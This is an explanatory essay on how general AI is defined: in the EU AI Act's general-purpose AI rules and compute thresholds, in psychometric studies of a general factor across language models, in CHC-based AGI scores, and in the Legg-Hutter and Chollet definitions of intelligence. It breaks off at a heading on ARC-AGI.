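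In 2023, Goertzel counted a system with added tools as an LLM system if the language model handled most of the task and coordinated the other components, and as something else if the model was just one component among several. By that test, today's agents are still LLM systems. The model selects which tool to use and what to do with the result, so its errors of judgement affect the whole system. Models can also now do some of what the harness used to do. Earlier Claude models needed a complicated harness to play Pokémon, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids.

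## General-purpose AI as lawmakers define it

A model that takes on new tasks from a prompt is hard to regulate because even its developer doesn't know everything people will use it for. The EU's AI Act covers such models under the name "general-purpose AI". The Act defines them by the range of tasks they can do and the range of products companies can build on them. A model can meet this definition while falling far short of AGI.

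### From "foundation model" to the AI Act

In August 2021, Rishi Bommasani and more than 100 colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, proposed the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data, generally by predicting parts of the data from other parts (self-supervision), and that people can adapt to many tasks. Their examples were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and people build on it.

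The European Commission had proposed the AI Act four months earlier. Its draft sorted AI by intended use, with strict rules for screening job applicants, for example, and hardly any for filtering spam. A model that can do both doesn't fit this scheme. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that general-purpose AI has no single risk category because its risk depends on the context. The problem became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators.

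In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for rules on "foundation models", which it defined much as Bommasani's group had. The final Act, from 2024, instead has a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models". "Foundation model" refers to what a model can do after adaptation, while the Act's term refers to what it can do already. BERT is a foundation model because engineers could fine-tune it for many tasks, but it could do very little without fine-tuning, so it would hardly qualify under the Act. Many people still use the two terms interchangeably, as Foo (2025) does in the Reuters story *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*.

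### Article 3(63), condition by condition

Under Article 3(63), which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model must meet three conditions:

- It displays "significant generality".
- It is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".
- Developers can integrate it into a variety of downstream systems or applications.

The Act does not define "significant generality". Under a rule of thumb in Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as general and competent at a wide range of tasks if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, also treats generality and competence at many tasks as a single question in its April 2025 working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation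 of the Commission guidelines*.

The condition on tasks requires a model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This rules out a pocket calculator, even though many professions use one. The Act doesn't specify how well the model must perform or whose performance to compare it with. The condition on integration is much easier to meet. A speech transcriber would meet it, because hospitals, courts and television companies could all build one into their software, but it would fail the condition on tasks because it can only transcribe.

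The definition depends little on how developers build the model. It mentions self-supervision only as an example, and recital 97 lists reinforcement learning among other common training methods. The definition does not mention neural networks, although essentially all the candidates today are neural networks. A program with no deep learning in it could therefore be a general-purpose AI model if it were broad enough.

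Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI *system*, which is based on a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A model becomes a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A product that restricts a chatbot model to answering "spam" or "not spam" is not a general-purpose system, even though the model is still general-purpose.

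The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing either definition. In Article 3, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) rewrites only the definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions of smaller companies. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

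### The training-compute criterion

Companies cannot easily tell from the phrase "significant generality" whether the Act covers their models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore contain an "indicative criterion" based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model meets the criterion if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

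For many language models, a simple rule gives the training compute C from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network computes its output, and backpropagation adds about four more operations. A model with one billion parameters trained with 10²³ operations would therefore process 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹), or about 17 trillion, tokens.

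Larger models reach the threshold with far less text. GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations for its training, so it would meet the criterion.

For other designs, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. The Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 50% utilisation, the training took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so the estimate for a model this close to the threshold could fall above or below it.

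The AI Office first proposed a threshold of 10²². It based that figure partly on models from university and non-profit research projects, which the Commission considered unrepresentative. The final version also dropped the legal term "presumption", as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

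The Commission emphasizes language because, in its view, models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators qualify on the weaker ground that they can produce many kinds of pictures. CLIP was one of the Stanford group's original examples of a foundation model, but it would not meet the criterion because it generates no content.

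### Five test cases

A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that can do an unusually wide range of tasks can still be general-purpose without meeting the criterion. The table shows how the Commission classifies five hypothetical models.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
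| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, it only transcribes |
| Image upscaler | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, it only sharpens images |
| Weather model | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Chess or video-game player | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Small language model with narrow abilities | 10²² | No, too little compute | No |

All five verdicts depend on the range of tasks each model can do. Compute does little to distinguish the models, since four of them have the same amount, and the criterion alone would misclassify the transcriber and the upscaler. It is odd that the upscaler meets the criterion, because it works from pictures, not text. If the small language model could do a wide range of tasks competently, it would count as general-purpose despite its low compute.

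A model trained only on computer code is harder to classify. The AI Office's draft suggested that such a model might be too narrow to count as general-purpose, because it could only code. The final guidelines omit this example and count code as text. It is unclear whether coding should count as one task or thousands, since AI agents do much of their work by writing and running programs.

### The separate threshold for systemic risk

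The Act also sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model that already counts as general-purpose has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches this threshold when trained on 17 trillion tokens, the same number that takes a one-billion-parameter model to 10²³. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

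The presumption applies only to models above the compute threshold. A provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

"High-impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, rather than people, so the standard rises as models improve.

### Objections to the definition

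*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that "significant generality" remains undefined, which leaves companies uncertain about their obligations. The Commission replies that these models have too many uses to list the tasks that matter. The AI Office considered benchmarks and judged them "too immature" in 2025, though the Commission may use them later. The Commission's defence seems fair for a law that mainly targets large chatbot models, which are clearly general. But it gives little help to the developer of a code-only model and no way to compare how general two chatbots are.

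Compute is also a weak proxy for ability, as the Commission admits. Its guidelines describe one model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose training compute of 7.5 × 10²² floating-point operations falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, and its 1.3 × 10²³ operations put it above. The guidelines don't name the models, but the figures match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Microsoft reported 69% for its model and Alibaba about 53% for the pretrained version of its own, so the weaker model is the one that meets the criterion.

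The main argument for using compute is convenience. A developer can estimate compute before training, from two numbers it already has, but can measure abilities only afterwards. The exceptions allow for correction, and Phi-3-mini could well qualify under them. Compute is a reasonable first filter, provided that regulators look at abilities in doubtful cases.

A more serious worry is that capable models trained with relatively little compute may fall outside the stricter rules on systemic risk. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The provider has to count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a student has 8 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens, of which a teacher with 200 billion parameters wrote 1 trillion. Training the student takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹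 × 5 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the teacher's tokens adds 4 × 10²³. The total is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁵ threshold, regardless of how much compute was used to train the teacher.

Extra reasoning at the time of use and a better harness don't count towards the threshold either, although both can raise a model's performance considerably.

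The Commission's power to designate models is meant for such cases, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to them. But a developer whose model stays below the threshold generally has no duty to notify anyone, so someone else has to notice the model's capabilities. The safeguard will probably work for a popular chatbot, but less reliably for a model with few users.

### Two other definitions

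The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts, uses "general-purpose AI" more loosely. It applies the term to any model that can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do so, and it sets no compute threshold. It treats AGI as a separate and more demanding idea.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the older term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This is almost the European Parliament's wording from 2023. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

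California's definition of a foundation model depends partly on how developers make the model, while the EU's definition of a general-purpose model depends almost entirely on what the model can do. An AI that became broadly capable by practising in simulations, with no broad dataset, could meet the EU's definition but not California's.

### What the category leaves out

None of these definitions requires human-level ability. The EU's definition requires competence at many tasks but, unlike the "levels of AGI" that researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed, doesn't measure it against human performance. GPT-3 would meet the Commission's criterion, though few people would call it AGI.

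A model also doesn't have to learn after release. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a model whose parameters never change after release can qualify. The same article allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so a chatbot that only answers questions can be as general-purpose in law as an agent that works alone for hours. A model can therefore be general-purpose in law without being AGI, and its legal status is not evidence that it is close to AGI.

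An AGI could also fall outside the legal category, because Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. However, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. An AGI that a laboratory used purely for research would still not be a general-purpose AI model in law, whereas a model like GPT-3 would probably become one as soon as a company offered it to European customers.

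## General intelligence as psychologists measure it

The AI Act gives no way to compare how general two chatbots are. Psychologists have measured general intelligence in people for more than a century, and several researchers have recently applied their methods to language models. Some check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, while other researchers test one model on many separate abilities and add up the results.

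### The positive correlation of mental tests

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at mental arithmetic, remembering digits and rotating shapes. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in many cultures, as well as in dogs, deer and orangutans.

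Spearman explained the pattern by a single general factor, which he called g. One common way to calculate it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose that people take five tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, so that the total variance is 5. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.875, the first component has a variance of

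1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5

which is 90% of the total. The 1 is a test's own variance, and 4 × 0.875 comes from its correlations with the other four. The remaining four components have a variance of only 0.125 each. With a more human correlation of 0.475, the first component would be 2.9, or 58%.

The share also depends on the number of tests. If the tests did not correlate at all, the first component would still account for 20% of the variance with five tests and 25% with four. So percentages from different sets of tests are only roughly comparable.

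A strong general factor does not imply high ability. Suppose one chatbot scores 1% on every test, another scores 2% on every test, and so on up to a tenth that scores 10%. The tests correlate perfectly and the first principal component explains all of the variance, yet all ten chatbots do badly on every test. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) were willing to use "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern of correlations at any level of ability, but most people who argue about AGI mean something more demanding.

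The percentage also describes a group of models. A single model can score high or low on the general factor compared with other models, but it has no correlations of its own. Factor analysis therefore cannot establish whether a particular model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is generally intelligent.

### g as a summary and g as a cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of a set of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that makes the scores correlate. Almost nobody disputes psychometric g. Spearman believed in psychological g and thought of it as a kind of mental energy, while the psychologist Arthur Jensen linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain.

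In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a general ability. If the mind has 1,000 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 processes, and their scores correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. This is close to the average correlation between people's scores on real tests. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more history.

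The positive manifold isn't evidence for any one of these theories over the others, because they all predict it. In people, g is at least a very good summary. Krakauer cites studies in which the g factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95, and others in which g predicted education, health and job performance.

Language models' scores on different tests have obvious common causes that have little to do with a general reasoning capacity. A developer with more money can afford more parameters, more data and better engineers, all of which help on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

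### One factor across hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and kept 591 that were reasonably distinct, since many were near-copies of each other. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

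Part of the difference comes from better measurement. People get tired and distracted and can answer only a limited number of questions, while a model can answer thousands. Psychologists measure a test's consistency by its reliability, which is 1 for a test with no random error. Two tests that correlate at 0.48 when each has a reliability of 0.80 would correlate at about 0.58 (0.48 / 0.80 × 0.97) if each had a reliability of 0.97, the median for the model tests. That increase is less than half of the gap between 0.48 and 0.73. The narrow choice of tests probably explains some of the rest, since none of the 12 covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

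Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had already taken the firmer view that current training and testing should be expected to produce achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. In this sense, a student who has memorised the answers to past exams has achievement. Their definition of intelligence requires solving novel problems, and it is hard to show that a problem is new to a model trained on much of the web. François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence on similar grounds.

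Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, cited in the *ADELE technical blog*, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which tests and models a researcher includes.

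### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer examined whether the general factor changes as developers change their methods. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so his main analysis covers 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, writing short programs and graduate-level science. The first component had an eigenvalue of 4.50 and explained 90% of the variance, the same as in the worked example.

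Progress over time explains part of that 90%, but not most of it. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, which would produce positive correlations even if skill at mathematics and skill at coding were unrelated among models of the same age. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contains the same warning. To account for this, Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark's scores and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77%, but all ten correlations remained positive.

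He also compared periods, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, when reasoning models arrived | 4 | 64% |

The 64% is very weak evidence because it is compatible with either a strong general factor or none. To see what chance would produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark 10,000 times and repeated the analysis. With seven models and four benchmarks, one in twenty shuffled datasets still had a first component above 64%. With only four models, chance produces even larger components, and Krakauer says the test cannot be applied.

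A better-supported fall, from 92% to 77%, appears between the first two periods, each of which has seven models tested on all five core benchmarks. But it happened before the reasoning models came out, so they can't have caused it. Krakauer attributes it to companies taking different paths, such as extra training on code. It could also have happened because the tests had become too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score near the top of a test, the small differences between them are partly noise, which weakens correlations. Fourteen models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

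Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills, because after he removed the first component, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. However, removing a component that five tests share equally forces the average to −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs, because what is left of the five scores must add up to zero for every model. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at +0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at +0.53, while school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. Hard reasoning and routine execution may therefore be partly separate skills, at least in these 19 models.

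Comparisons with people are also complicated because the models learned from overlapping collections of web text, and their developers knew the benchmarks and worked to improve the models' performance on them. Both could make scores rise together without any shared capacity for reasoning.

### A single index of capability

A good summary score is enough for many practical purposes. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category, and used this agreement to justify a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in a straight line with its capability until it reaches 100%. If model A took only an old test, model C only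 a new one, and model B both, B's results link the two tests, so A and C can be compared.

The index predicts individual scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension closely approximates the results on 39 benchmarks. "Claudiness" is what remains after removing that dimension. An index like this helps forecasters track progress over years in which individual benchmarks become too easy to be useful.

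But neither the index nor g can detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, the scores don't vary, and the test contributes nothing to any factor. A general factor could explain 90% of the variance in a group of models' scores even if every model lacked an ability that all healthy adults have.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and a definition of AGI

Looking for missing abilities requires a list of the abilities people have, and the most widely used one comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which they have already learned. His student John Horn added further abilities. John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test data and in 1993 arranged the abilities in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning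 in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Horn disagreed with Carroll about the top level because he never accepted g.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this list into a test for machines. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. The 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of it; and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed CHC. They selected ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a perfect score is 100%.

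| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
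| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, and some later work uses that figure. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so the models of 2026 have no official score and the 57% is not a current estimate.

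Each ability counts for at most 10 points, which limits how much exceptional strength in one area can raise the total. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that solved famous open problems would score no higher in that subject. The limit fits a definition based on a well-educated adult, but it also means much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming would hardly affect the score.

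Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most important gap. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that make a model seem more complete than it is. For example, a user can paste a whole project into the prompt, using working memory in place of long-term memory, or give the model a search engine to look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. They argue that long prompts are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

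This makes the zero harder to interpret for an agent that keeps notes in files. The agent could pass that part of the test by retrieving yesterday's shopping list, even though its parameters had not changed. A grader might therefore give points to the whole agent but not to the model alone. Remembering a list is also easier than improving with practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports "little evidence of AI learning from experience" when models repeatedly played a complex board game.

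Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally because they wanted to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Reaction time is one of ten speed tasks, which together count for ten points, as much as general knowledge or reasoning. The framework lists tasks but does not fix the questions, so two careful graders can arrive at different totals.

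### What an average can hide

A machine with nine scores of 90 and one of 0 has an arithmetic mean of 81, which sounds close to human level. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that an AI with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

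Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total instead. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ between 0 and 1, he uses the power mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at lower values the weakest abilities count for even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%, using the version of the scores that totals 58% for GPT-5.

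A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zero scores with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would give 31%, and one billionth would give 8%, although no memory test could measure the difference between these replacement values. The combined score is less sensitive to the choice and would rise only to about 29% with one thousandth.

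Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. Much of GPT-5's low coherence score therefore comes from lacking a single ability, memory storage.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on a hard set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

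A more basic question is whether one missing ability should lower the total score so much. Fourati holds that a system with no long-term memory or perception cannot count as general. But a blind person would score close to zero on visual processing, and therefore on the geometric mean, and nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. Henry Molaison, the best-known amnesia patient in psychology, could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that people can still reason after losing the ability to store new memories, but may not be able to live and work independently. Choosing an averaging formula does not settle which of these abilities "general intelligence" should refer to.

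### Whether human tests measure the same thing in models

An intelligence test takes an hour or two and covers a small sample of what a person can do. Psychologists can generalise from it because they know how the tested abilities relate to untested ones in people. Vocabulary, for instance, is a good indicator of intelligence partly because people hear a limited number of words, and those who learn faster remember more of them. A language model has processed trillions of words, so a perfect vocabulary score is poor evidence that it learns quickly.

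GPT-5's profile illustrates the difficulty. It receives full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person, who has to store mathematics in long-term memory to learn it. A model learns mathematics during training, through a separate process that normally stops before release.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely less on such inferences because they test many narrow abilities directly. They also advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a model has seen the originals in training. But results can still depend heavily on how a researcher presents a task. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation. Their example of a test for this ability is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player must discover an unstated rule for matching cards and notice when it changes. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did better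 on card sorting than on the study's two other tests, and that the top models matched or exceeded people when the cards were described in words.

Their test of spatial working memory compares people and models more closely. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Working from memory, eleven people averaged about 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version. When they could see their earlier moves, they did almost perfectly across the test. The models always had the full record of moves, but several scored near zero on the hard picture version. In one comparison, adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. A low score can therefore have different causes, since the main difficulty was remembering the moves for people and using a record they already had, especially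 in pictures, for models.

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a classic test of fluid reasoning in which people complete a pattern of shapes, and their scores are usually a good indicator of g. Among the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with average performance on other benchmarks. The sample is small, but a correlation this low is what one would expect if the test mainly measured how well a model reads pictures.

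Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the tasks were hard for each of the ten models with which were hard for people. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as those between individual people. For the other eight models, they were near zero or negative. The result is preliminary because the study included only 11 people and a handful of tasks. If later models follow the same pattern, human tests may become a better guide to which tasks are hard for models, though models could make similar errors while solving the problems differently.

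## General intelligence as the ability to learn new skills

Human intelligence tests are a poor guide to how quickly a model learns, so two definitions of general intelligence try to capture learning more directly. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score a machine by how well it does across all possible environments when it isn't told which one it is in. François Chollet scores a machine by how little prior knowledge and experience it needs to learn new skills.

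### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled dozens of informal definitions into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, an agent acts step by step, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a reward. The total reward can never exceed 1. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to find out what earns rewards. Its universal intelligence is

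Υ = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program that prints it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

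Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter regard choosing 10 as the intelligent response, so they give more weight to environments in which simple explanations are right. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their wide range of environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor.

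The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

However, the weights can also favour a narrow agent. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2 and 1/8. A specialist earns 1.0 in the simpler one and 0 in the other, while an all-rounder earns 0.6 in both:

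Specialist: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.50

All-rounder: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.375

The all-rounder would need to score 0.8 in both environments to match the specialist in the simpler one. A specialist in the 3-bit environment would get only 0.125, so the measure penalises narrowness in complex tasks much more than in simple ones. The full measure includes infinitely many environments, which makes it harder for any one to dominate the score, but the simplest still count the most.

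How simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be very simple. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that if the choice of reference machine is unrestricted, then for any computable agent there is one that puts the agent's score as close as you like to the maximum.

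Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but say that building a test from the definition is not straightforward. There is no agreed score for GPT-6 Astra or a human being. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

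### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes general intelligence as a matter of degree within some range of tasks, not a position on a single absolute scale. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would be helpless on Venus. Human thinking also suits some tasks better than others. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest. Chollet argues that at present we can meaningfully assess general intelligence only within the range of tasks that matter to people.

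He also separates intelligence from skill. Intelligence, on his definition, is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If we leave out several weights, the contribution of one task to a system's score is

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. In simplified form, a system's score is this difficulty divided by the sum of its relevant knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with 0.2 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 0.1 units of experience and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The other needs 1.0 units and scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. The full formula defines these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

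The denominator is there because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more training data. For example, a program could store a good action for each of billions of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, use the action stored for the most similar one. With enough examples it would play very well, but it would be useless at a different game. More data would improve its play without making it any better at learning. Developers can also raise skill with prior knowledge, by writing the rules for a task into the program, as Deep Blue's makers did.

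Skill at chess is good evidence of a person's intelligence because a strong player must have learned the game, using abilities that would also help with other things. In the case of the chess computer Deep Blue, its engineers did most of that learning.

Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, since an agent usually misses rewards while it works out what to do. But it does not penalise prior knowledge, so a program with ready-made strategies for the simplest environments would score well. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out computing resources, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Chollet's formula does not count brain size either, so it is compatible with this argument.

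*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to it. An elderly engineer might now learn slowly but still solve hard problems with what she knows. Most people would call her intelligent, though she would rate low by Chollet's definition. Still, his definition seems to capture the part of intelligence that matters most for a machine facing unfamiliar work.

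In 2019, Chollet thought deep learning models were conceptually similar to the program that looks up the nearest stored situation. He accepted that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, but said that high skill alone would not show that they did. Alongside his definition of intelligence, he published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI.

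### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

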